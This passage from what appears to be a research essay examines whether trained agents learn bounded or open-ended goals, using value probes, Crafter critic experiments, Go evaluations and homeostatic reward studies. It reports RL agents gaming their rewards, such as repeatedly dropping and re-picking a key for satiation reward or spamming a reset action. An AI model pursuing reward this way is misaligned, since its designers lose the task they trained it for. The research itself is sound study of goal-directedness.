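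Next, the researcher trains another agent with the cap at twenty. If the bend moves from ten to twenty, the target is the likely cause. If it stays at ten, the cause is something else, perhaps a display that can't show larger numbers. Both agents need to be trained on the same range of amounts. Otherwise the agent with the higher target will also have seen larger amounts, and that difference could explain why the bend moved.

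The last step is to change the readout inside the network. Raising the value of every action equally wouldn't change which one the agent chooses, so the edit has to change the difference between their values. For example, the researcher could edit the activations of a threshold agent with five units so that the advantage of adding reads as zero, and see whether the agent stops collecting.

When Luo and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that their probe used, the effects on the models' choices were limited and inconsistent. They had more success with edits based on how activations change when the values of actions differ, such as when one cell of a map switches from free to blocked. They compared these edits with random and shuffled ones to check whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. In the web shop, using the probe to guide the edits raised the average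 reward of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452.

### A value probe that may have been counting squares

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the game to show that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in model of its environment. They probed for the agent's future moves, examined how its plans formed, and edited the plans to see whether its behaviour changed.

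*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar agent and also looked for a value estimate in its activations. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the output of the agent's critic. Probes that used the whole board's activations explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer. Probes that used the activations for one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%.

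The higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the critic computes its output from the network's final layer through only one further layer of 256 units, so the information had to be in that final layer in some form. Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that their probes found a separate evaluation of plans. Averaging the activations over all the squares barely lowered the scores, which stayed between 95.2% and 99.5%. They think the probes were probably indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Other probes had already shown that the network represents its future moves, and the number of squares ahead almost fully determines the value. With γ at 0.97, for instance, the bonus for finishing is worth 7.4 when it is ten steps away and 4.0 when it is thirty. The researchers also looked for signs that the single-square probes were picking up the values of different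 plans, and found none.

An unsolvable level might distinguish the two explanations. An agent that paces in a small circle until time runs out will step on few squares, so a probe that counts squares should give a high value, while a true value estimate should be low.

The study also shows that a good probe score is weak evidence that a network uses the information. The probe for the directions in which boxes would move had an F1 score of 86.4. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. Editing the activations to change that probe's output changed the agent's actions accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The probe for the agent's own directions scored 72.3, but edits worked only 7.1% of the time. The probe for the next box that the agent would push scored 74.2, and edits worked 5.5% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report this test for the value probe.

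### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in models that answer mathematics, science and coding questions. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the value of a half-finished answer is the chance that the final answer will be correct.

Xu and colleagues trained their probe, a small two-layer network, with the temporal-difference error used to train critics. At the end of an answer, the probe learns to match the reward. At every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), it learns to match its own estimate for the next token, multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.99999. A reward 1,000 tokens away therefore loses only about 1% of its value. They chose this method because a probe trained directly on the final reward could predict it from fixed features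 of the question alone.

They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although each is one number in the list that a layer passes on. To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics needed these neurons, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, where the unaltered model scored 75.2%. Wanda is an existing method for finding important parts of a network.

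| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Setting the same neurons in layer 2 to zero did much less harm to factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

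So the model needs these neurons for reasoning, but the reason may not be that they carry value. Removing neurons the model needs for arithmetic would also ruin its mathematics and leave its memory for facts intact. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that some of the chosen neurons overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Setting a large activation to zero can disrupt a network whatever the activation represents. A small experiment in *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* suggests that the choice of zero can also affect the result. Setting one component of a language model to zero cut a feature's activity by 57%, while setting the component to its average raised that activity by 7%.

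Before the model starts its answer, the probe is only modestly accurate. It ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone is right 62% of the time, and for one model it beats the probe on both sets. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy is mostly above 80%.

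Many of the same neurons stand out in the model before reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept only the top 1%, the overlap between the original model and a version trained with rewards was 0.283, against 0.005 for random choices. Overlap here is the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one set. The original model had never received this reward, so it is unlikely to have learned to pursue it. The neurons may therefore reflect an ability to judge how well an answer is going, without a goal of making it go well. Neither this study nor the Sokoban one tested amounts beyond a target, so they can't show whether an objective is bounded.

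### Telling value from progress

When reward comes only at the end of a task, value and progress are nearly the same. If the prize is 10 and success is certain, the value with n steps left is $10\gamma^n$, so an exact count of the remaining steps gives the exact value. The difference matters for a value curve because progress always has a ceiling. If a task ends when the agent has collected all twenty units in a building, a progress readout would reach its maximum at twenty, even for an agent that would have gone on collecting forever.

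Networks represent how far along they are in a task. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a language model's answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the probe for one model was off by 34.5 tokens on average, compared with 70.2 for a constant guess. In another model, the predicted length jumped by about 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often marks a change of mind. A value probe could fall at the same moment, and that reading alone wouldn't show whether the model's prospects had worsened or it just had more left to write. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes sorted points in a model's reasoning into ten stages of progress with about 29% accuracy, against 10% by chance. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes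 similar probes for networks that control robots.

One basic control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well it does when the labels have nothing to do with the activations. When Merzouk and colleagues did this, the average error rose to between 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, almost as bad as the constant guess. The robot study repeats the comparison with larger and larger probes, because a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues also checked for this by training probes on the raw Sokoban board. The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better, so the activations contained something that wasn't easy to get from the board.

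None of these controls rules out that the probe is reading progress, which really is present in the activations. Testing for that requires a rival predictor. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares its probes with a predictor based only on the number of tokens and turns so far. It also keeps all attempts at the same task on one side of the train-test split, so a probe can't score well by memorizing which tasks are hard. Merzouk and colleagues found that, at the start of an answer, simple features of the prompt, such as its length and wording, gave about half of their probe's improvement over a constant guess.

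The agent's own behavior can also distort a probe's results. An agent that always stops at ten units produces almost no data above ten, and the number of units it has will be closely correlated with the time left. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) deals with this kind of problem by also testing its probes on random play. In the store, random play would include agents with fifteen units early in an episode and others with two units near the end.

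The most direct way to distinguish a value estimate from a progress estimate is to change the reward while keeping progress fixed. If two tasks both have ten steps left, but one gives a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 10, a value estimate should be twice as high for the second task, while a progress estimate should be the same for both. Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and change the number of steps left, which should change a value estimate only as much as discounting predicts. If the network has learned both value and progress, researchers need a separate probe for each, and can then check whether the plateau remains after accounting for progress.

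### Are there too many ways to build a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can't probe for goals directly because goals are multiply realisable, meaning that systems that work in very different ways can have the same goal. Two agents might both seek cheese without sharing any internal feature, and even one agent might have several mechanisms for the same goal. A probe of the network's internals would then have nothing consistent to find.

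To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then used another classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for reliable statistics, both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of classifier might explain this result, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

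This seems a stronger argument against comparing raw weights than against reading activations. In a network with a hidden layer, we can reorder the hidden units without changing what the network does, and ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders. A classifier given only a list of weights has to treat all of these orders as the same network. A value probe doesn't have this problem, because the researcher trains it on one network, where the units stay in the same order. The researcher also knows which observation produced each set of activations.

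Running the small networks would probably have been enough to tell them apart, because networks trained on a task should usually sort labelled points from that task better than the other networks do. The difference between the goals was therefore probably in the weights, but in a form that the classifier couldn't use.

Researchers have found similar information in quite different networks by training a new probe for each one. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements from two other Sokoban networks, with F1 scores of 72.3 and 84.5, although one of them has no memory from step to step. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes recovered the location of the goal and plans several steps long from a language model's activations. These probes found information an agent needs to reach a goal, but not how much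 of something would be enough, which might be harder to find.

Parts of the objection still apply to value curves. If an agent has a second mechanism that becomes active only at very large amounts, a probe trained at ordinary amounts could miss it. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a mouse may search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, the agent in the store might respond to a number on a screen, and its plateau at ten could disappear if the screen counted in dozens. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research which found that mouse brains track progress through a task and need not represent the particular goal. If trained agents work like this, the confusion between value and progress could be built into the agent, and no choice of probe would remove it.

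The objection is most serious for an agent whose goal is unknown. Return is a sum of rewards, so training a probe to predict it requires choosing a reward function, and the obvious choice is the one used to train the agent. But even if the agent learned a different goal, the probe may still be able to predict the training reward from the agent's activations, because information about that reward was useful during training. Training the probe on other agents with known goals doesn't solve the problem. Different networks can represent value in different ways (multiple realisability), so there is little reason to expect the probe to work on a new agent. The remaining options are readouts that don't assume a reward, such as the agent's own critic or a value direction, and edits that test whether the agent's choices depend on what those readouts measure.

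## What does the critic of a game-playing agent show as its rewards run out?

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, as a test for learning agents. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat, drink and sleep. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play Crafter and studied whether its critic had learned the rules of the game. They weren't trying to find out whether the agent had a target, but they changed what the agent was holding and recorded the critic's estimate, which is most of what a test for a target requires.

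### Twenty-two rewards, each available once

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and eating a ripe plant. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeats. Many achievements depend on others. For example, collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, and collecting a diamond requires an iron one. The agent also receives 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and −0.1 for each point it loses. Health goes up to nine, and the episode ends if it reaches zero.

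Naderi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method, with a discount factor of 0.99. Training ran for 100 billion steps, but they studied the version saved at 10 billion, when improvement had started to slow. That version played 10,000 new episodes with its weights frozen, producing about 9.4 million steps of data. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes. Diamonds and ripe plants are the hardest achievements for other agents too. *Craftax* (2024) describes the fast version of Crafter used here and reports that a PPO agent with memory collected diamonds fairly reliably after a billion steps but very rarely ate a plant.

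To test the critic, the researchers altered recorded states and checked whether its estimates followed the order that the game's rules imply. For diamonds, they took states just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. The version with both correctly received the highest estimate in 95.61% of 3,483 states. The same test for iron and the stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.67% of states. The estimate was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.31% of states, by 0.652 on average. The critic therefore does more than react to the sight of something valuable. However, the percentages measure only whether the order was right, not the size of the differences.

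### Why the estimate falls

In an episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the critic's estimate started high and dropped quickly as the agent completed achievements. By step 300 the agent had nearly everything except the diamond, and the estimate was close to zero. It rose briefly around step 610, when the agent found a diamond, and then fell back.

This agent has no memory, so its critic's estimate of the stage of the game must depend on the current observation, where the inventory is the best clue. When the researchers added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn to an empty inventory, the value estimate generally fell. In a larger test, they took observations one fifth and four fifths of the way through each episode and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of episode pairs, both observations received a lower estimate with the late-game inventory than with the early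 one.

The value curve should fall as one-time rewards run out. Suppose the agent completes an achievement every twenty steps. At γ = 0.99, its value is 4.4 with 22 achievements left, 2.8 with five left, 0.8 with one left and 0 with none. An agent that wants exactly 22 achievements and one that wants as many as it can get would have the same values, because only 22 are available. The curve for the store with room for only twenty units fell for the same reason, although its agent wanted every unit.

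The inventory result is even weaker evidence of a target, because the items seem to lower the estimate by marking how late it is, not by satisfying a want. Naderi and colleagues mention that the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone in view when the agent has a wood pickaxe than when it doesn't, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the stone. An agent that had just gathered enough tools would have no reason to value a state less because it had a useful one. The swap also changed all twelve inventory entries at once, so it doesn't show how the estimate changes with the amount of any single item. All the results come from a single training run.

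### Walking into lava

Stepping into lava ends an episode immediately, and 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes ended that way. The critic's estimate just before the agent stepped in was negative in 71.84% of these cases. Food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2%, but the agent still had full health in 57.2%. Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative estimate "depressed" and compare the agent to successful people who have nothing left to achieve.

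The reward scheme offers a simpler explanation. Once the agent has every achievement and full health, it can earn more only by losing health and then regaining it. If it loses a point and recovers it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starving is worse, because the agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health and may not recover any, while lava carries no penalty.

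In about 60% of the episodes that ended in lava, the agent had not collected a diamond and so had left at least one reward uncollected, which doesn't fit well with an agent that stops because it has had enough. It ended 64.2% of its diamond-free episodes in lava, compared with 78.0% of the episodes in which it collected a diamond. A diamond 300 steps away is worth only about 0.05 after discounting, half as much as a point of health, so the agent can run out of rewards worth waiting for well before it runs out of achievements. Some of the deaths may also be accidents. The low food and water levels suggest otherwise, but that evidence would be stronger if we knew how often those levels are low at other times.

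Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way and did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. Part of the improvement may have come from the training schedule. The new agent's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell over its whole 10-billion-step run, whereas the original agent was only a tenth of the way through its schedule by 10 billion steps.

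*CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the same game, reports that its own agents, without a death penalty, also ended episodes early once they could unlock nothing more. The project then trained networks to imitate agents with and without a death penalty of 10. Networks that imitated the unpenalised agents survived for 324 steps on average, and those that imitated the penalised agents survived for 7,191. Both kinds of agent had the same limited set of achievements to unlock. So whether an agent stops collecting and quits depends heavily on the penalty for quitting, and is poor evidence about whether it has reached a target.

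### Food, water and a full meter

The food and water experiment comes closest to showing satiety. Naderi and colleagues took 9,473 states from five steps before the agent drank, with water in view. They set the agent's health to two or nine and its water level to zero or nine. They compared the critic's value estimate for each state with its estimate after they replaced all the visible water with grass. The difference is how much the nearby water adds to the estimate. They did the same for food with 9,692 states, removing the cows.

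Nearby water should raise the critic's value estimate most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health. It did in 82.25% of states, and the equivalent result held for food in 83.24%. Most of the failures came from comparing low health with high health. With health fixed at two, water raised the estimate more when the agent's water meter was empty than when it was full in 98.47% of states, and the same was true of food and the food meter in 99.82%. A resource therefore almost always adds less to the estimate when the agent's need for it is met, as Millidge's account of hunger would predict.

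But the water meter stops at nine, so an agent with nine units gains nothing from another drink, whatever its goal. A value estimate that levels off there doesn't show that the goal is bounded. Water in Crafter is also only a means to health. Health falls when food, water or energy runs out and recovers when the agent has some of all three, so a larger reserve mainly lets the agent wait longer before drinking again. If the meter went up to twenty, the critic of an agent trained with it would probably still assign value to a drink at nine.

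The experiment used only the two ends of the meter, so it can't show whether the decline is steady from zero to nine or reaches nothing at five. Measuring the critic's estimates at every level in between would be easy and would show whether they level off before the meter is full.

A cap on satiety can make a foraging agent behave as if it has had enough. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) describes agents that search a simulated field for food. Their satiety runs from 0 to 100 and falls steadily, and the reward at each frame equals the current satiety. The agents that could read their own satiety often paused in front of food when they were nearly full, then ate it later. They were apparently waiting for room, because anything above 100 would be wasted. Even so, more satiety always meant more reward for these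 agents.

Sokoloski and colleagues' critics also moved in the opposite direction from Crafter's. Higher satiety strongly predicted a higher estimate, as expected when reward depends on satiety. For one type of agent, satiety and the time until the next meal together explained about three quarters of the variation in the critic's output. But the researchers fitted only straight lines, so if the estimates had levelled off at a satiety of 80, this would only have lowered the share of variation explained. An earlier study, *Graying the black box* (2016), found that value estimates in the submarine game Seaquest closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies present, though this was only a correlation in ordinary play.

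### What happens when the supply is still there

Most Go programs, by contrast, receive a reward for winning and nothing for the margin. Their objective is a threshold, because winning by half a point earns the full reward even though there are usually more points to take.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to estimate Black's chance of winning under 41 settings of komi, the points that White receives for moving second. Lowering the komi by one is equivalent to giving Black a point, so the outputs form a value curve. The paper gives the following estimates for one position.

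| Komi | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's estimated chance of winning | 0.340 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.599 |

The estimate climbs in steps. Going from 7.5 to 6.5 adds about 0.08, but going from 6.5 to 5.5 adds almost nothing. Under Chinese scoring the difference in territory is nearly always odd (only 1.5% of the network's training games ended with an even one), so every second point hardly ever changes who wins. A researcher who tested only 6.5 and 5.5 would find a plateau caused by the scoring rules and might mistake it for the target. Over the whole range in the example, from 12.5 down to −3.5, the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.80 without levelling off, because the game is still undecided.

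The levelling off appears once a player is clearly ahead. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a program for Go on a small board, modelled the chance of winning as an S-shaped curve,

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where d is the expected lead in points and β measures how certain that lead is. With β = 1, an extra point raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73 when the players are level, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 when the program is five points ahead. At that stage the program can hardly tell a good move from one that wastes points, so it wastes them.

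Morandin and colleagues then changed the evaluation so that the program judged moves as though the game were even. Playing White against the weakest of its test opponents, the program had been winning by 7.5 points on average, and the change raised that margin by 23.7 points. The extra points had therefore been available before the change, and the program had passed them up because its evaluation was flat. This is much better evidence of a met target than anything in Crafter, because the program could have taken more points and altering its value estimate altered its choices. However, the S shape of the curve was part of the program's design, so it is not a discovery.

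A similar limitation applies to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which predicted the value output of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from the difference in pieces between the two sides. The learned weights were close to the piece values given in chess books. But the prediction passed through a function that flattens at both ends, so the levelling off was again built in.

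### Measurements that would separate the two explanations

The diamond experiment on the Crafter agent used only states from just before the first diamond, so it doesn't show how the critic values another one. A researcher could extend it by setting the number of diamonds the agent holds in those states to zero, one, two or three, and measuring how much the visible diamond adds to the estimate each time. Subtracting the estimate without the visible diamond would remove most of the effect of a fuller inventory. No tool in Crafter requires diamonds, so the agent has no practical use for a spare.

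If the critic has learned that only the first diamond earns a reward, a visible diamond should raise its value estimate by up to about 1 when the agent holds none and by about 0 when it holds one or more. The supply would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't explain the drop. If the diamond still adds close to 1 when the agent already has three, the critic assigns value to every diamond the agent can reach. The researcher would also need to record how often the actor chooses to mine the diamond at each count.

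The "Gathering" agent in *CrafterDojo* would make a good comparison because it earns the usual rewards plus 0.1 for each item it gains, including diamonds. A visible diamond should therefore add about 1.1 to the critic's value estimate before the agent collects its first one and about 0.1 afterward, as long as the agent has room to carry more. Networks that imitated this agent remade tools they already had 39.5 times per episode, against 7.6 times for networks that imitated an agent without the bonus. The test would have to replace the diamond with bare ground instead of the stone that Naderi and colleagues used, because the Gathering agent could also mine stone for 0.1, and the 0.1 difference would disappear.

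A drop to zero would show that the agent aims for only one diamond, but it might still want as many different achievements as possible. Editing the existing agent can't settle this, because the agent never had a twenty-third achievement to pursue. As with the fuel cells in the small warehouse, its training reward fits both goals equally well.

The researcher would have to train two new agents in a version of Crafter where completed achievements sometimes become available again, with a marker on the screen when they do. One agent would get a reward of 1 for every completion, and the other would get nothing after its tenth. Both would need to see their completion count, and to have a penalty for dying so that they kept playing.

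Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, shows why a comparison like this matters. He rewarded agents in simple maze games for relieving needs that built up over time, such as a need to pick things up. This seemed to help them explore, but the benefit disappeared when he compared them with agents that had no needs and were rewarded for each event only once per episode. In the modified Crafter, an experimenter would measure how much a newly available achievement adds to each critic's estimate after the tenth completion. If it still raises the uncapped agent's estimate but adds nothing to the capped agent's, the target must be the cause, because both agents have the same supply.

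## When a system is given a target, does it learn one?

Nobody had given the Crafter agent a target, so a missing plateau in its critic's value estimate might only mean that the agent had no bounded goal to detect. A better check on the method uses a system whose designers wrote a target into its reward or instructions. If the value estimate doesn't level off or turn around at that known target, a missing plateau in another agent is weak evidence of an open-ended goal. A failed check needs careful interpretation, though, because the system may never have learned the target, or may have learned it and produced a curve with an unexpected shape.

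### Hunger, thirst and drive

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, the theory that Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014, is a natural place to look, because every reward in it comes from a target. Each quantity that the body regulates has a setpoint, and a need is the distance from it. Drive combines all the needs into one number,

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $h_i$ is the current amount of quantity i, $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, and n and m are constants. The reward is the fall in drive, which is why an accurate critic should give its lowest estimate at the setpoint.

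To match how animals behave, Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2. With only one need, drive is then the squared distance from the setpoint, so an animal that is five units short of food gets rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 from the next five units. The two units after that bring −1 and −3. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that eating at or beyond the setpoint earns a negative reward. In this example, the rewards fall through zero in equal steps, with no sharp corner at the target.

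An unmet second need reduces the reward for meeting the first. An animal that is two units short of food and has all the water it needs gets a reward of 3 from one unit of food. If it is also three units short of water, the same unit of food lowers its drive only from 9.85 to 9.06, for a reward of 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin include this effect because hunger and thirst compete in real animals. It can mislead anyone plotting a value curve, because an agent that gets thirstier as it eats will seem to lose interest in food faster than it really does.

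Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with a temperature setpoint learned to do the same when Keramati and Gutkin let it choose between a warming response and doing nothing.

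An agent with a target can have a good reason to go past it. Suppose a simulated animal is rewarded for keeping its food level close to a setpoint. It loses one unit of food per step, the nearest meal is ten steps away, and it can return to the setpoint as soon as it gets there. With γ = 0.9, its discounted deviations from the setpoint add up to 23.8 if it sets out exactly at the setpoint and 15.4 if it sets out three units above. Three units above is the best starting level, so its value curve would peak there even though its estimates are perfect. Moving the meal next to the animal would bring the peak back to the setpoint, so a researcher should vary the distance to food before treating the location of a peak as the target.

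### A network with two setpoints

Keramati and Gutkin's theory treats time as separate steps, and the body changes only when the animal acts. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, rebuilt the theory with neural networks for an agent whose body keeps changing even while it rests. The agent moves around a square room that contains two resources. Its setpoint is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and it starts with very little of either. It can walk, run, eat or rest, and it gets tired both from moving too long and from going too long without sleep. Laurencon and colleagues report that the agent learned to regulate its internal state.

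In place of a value function, this agent has what Laurencon and colleagues call a deviation function,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} D(\tau)\, d\tau\right]$$

where D(τ) is the drive at a time τ from now. J is the total discounted drive that the agent expects over the rest of its life, so lower is better. It depends on how far the agent is from its setpoints, and not on how fast that distance is shrinking, which makes −J the equivalent of a value estimate for reward on the level. If the agent has learned its targets, and food is close by, J should be lowest near 1 for the first resource and near 2 for the second.

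Having two setpoints in one agent helps rule out accidental causes of the bends. Both resources pass through the same network and the same training, so an accidental feature of the network, such as a cap on its output, would be unlikely to put one bend at 1 and the other at 2. To find where a bend falls, a researcher would hold one resource at its setpoint, vary the other from well below to well above its own, and plot J.

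Even a perfect result would be less impressive because the network receives the difference between the amount of each of the two resources and its setpoint, rather than the amounts themselves. If someone changed a setpoint from 1 to 3 after training, the bend would move to 3 without any change to the network's weights, because the input would be different. The network has to learn that a difference of zero is good, which is easier than learning how much is enough. Testing an agent that saw only raw amounts would be harder and more informative, and it would be closer to the case that matters, where nobody knows the target.

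Monkeys lose their appetite for a particular food as they eat it, although they have no labelled setpoint. In the 1980s, Edmund Rolls and colleagues recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds to the taste of food, while monkeys ate their fill. Neurons that had responded strongly to a food responded less as the monkey filled up on it, but they still responded to other foods, so general tiredness can't explain the decline. These responses are closer to the advantage of adding than to a value estimate, because they track how much the next mouthful is worth rather than how good it is to be full.

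### A reward with a ceiling of 0.75

A good test of whether an agent learns the target it is given would offer an easy way to reach that target. Metoyer did this with two small maze tasks in November 2026, in the same project that compared needs with one-time rewards. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Completing a task earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes.

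The agent also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The satiation reward at each step is the fall in drive. A need can't go below zero, so the agent can reach its target but not overshoot it, and the goal behaves like a threshold.

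Metoyer proves that no behaviour can collect more than 0.75 of this reward in an episode. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

The middle terms cancel, as they did with potential shaping, and $D_T$ is never negative, so the total can't exceed $D_0$, which is 0.75. An agent can't exceed this limit by letting a need build up and then relieving it, because it loses as much reward while the need grows as it gains from the relief. With discounting the limit is still 0.75, because the loss comes before the gain and is discounted less.

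He then gave some agents a reset, an action that sets all three needs to zero at once. An agent that uses it on the first step earns the whole 0.75 and can still finish the task. Metoyer calculated what various plans would earn on 200 layouts of each maze. At the settings where he trained agents with the reset, the best plans he found used it once or twice and then finished the task, for a discounted total of at least 1.462 on every layout. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75, so the reward gave the agents no reason to abandon the task.

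Most of them failed it anyway. In the table, a run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Normalisation means rescaling the advantages within each small batch of training data, a common step in PPO.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
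| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. With normalisation on, agents that had no satiation reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs, so having a need they could satisfy without effort was worse than having no needs.

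### What the agents with a reset had learned

In the four DoorKey settings, the agents with the reset chose their actions almost at random. Metoyer measured how spread out the agents' choices were using entropy, which for seven possible actions is highest at 1.946, when every action is equally likely. The median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. Near-random behaviour does not fit well with the idea that the agents had satisfied themselves and lost interest in the maze, or with the idea that they had developed an endless appetite for pressing the button.

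The agents weren't quite random, since they pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, and a random agent would press it on 14%. They pressed more often when needs grew faster, which makes sense because a press is then worth more. One step after a reset, pressing again gains about 0.0001 if needs grow by 1/160 per step, and about 0.002 if they grow by 1/40. Apart from this small adjustment, the agents wandered about, picking up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opening the door in only 14% to 17%.

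Metoyer suggests, but didn't test, that the frequent small rewards for satiation may have masked the rare large reward for reaching the goal. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs low without any learning. When he replayed the trained agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum satiation reward, so they had almost nothing left to gain from it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset reached the goal at some point in training, half of them within about 27,000 of their 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had shown signs of learning the task first.

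This is mainly a failure to learn and shouldn't be counted as an open-ended goal that emerged from a bounded reward. An agent with the goal of unlimited relief would have learned something definite, such as pressing whenever its needs had grown. A small penalty on the reset also fixed the problem, with all 20 runs solving DoorKey at 0.1 per press, compared with 3 of 20 at 0.01. Before running the higher penalty, Metoyer had written down a prediction that 3 of 20 runs would succeed.

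The agents without a reset behaved much more as if they had a runaway goal. In DoorKey, with normalisation on, some of them kept dropping the key and picking it up again. None did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The habit lost them reward, and their reward had a proven ceiling, but an observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that they wanted to pick up as many keys as possible. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents with this habit kept the need to pick things up at 0.10 to 0.33 on average, while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. Their satiation reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

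Whether the habit appeared depended on details unrelated to the target. With normalisation off, it appeared in none of the DoorKey runs. In KeyCorridor it appeared early in training, but almost every agent later lost it. Each agent sees its own needs as part of its observation, so there is a fairly simple way to test what the key-droppers were pursuing. A researcher could set the pick-up need to zero and see whether the agent still reaches for the key. If it stops, it was regulating that need, to the detriment of the others.

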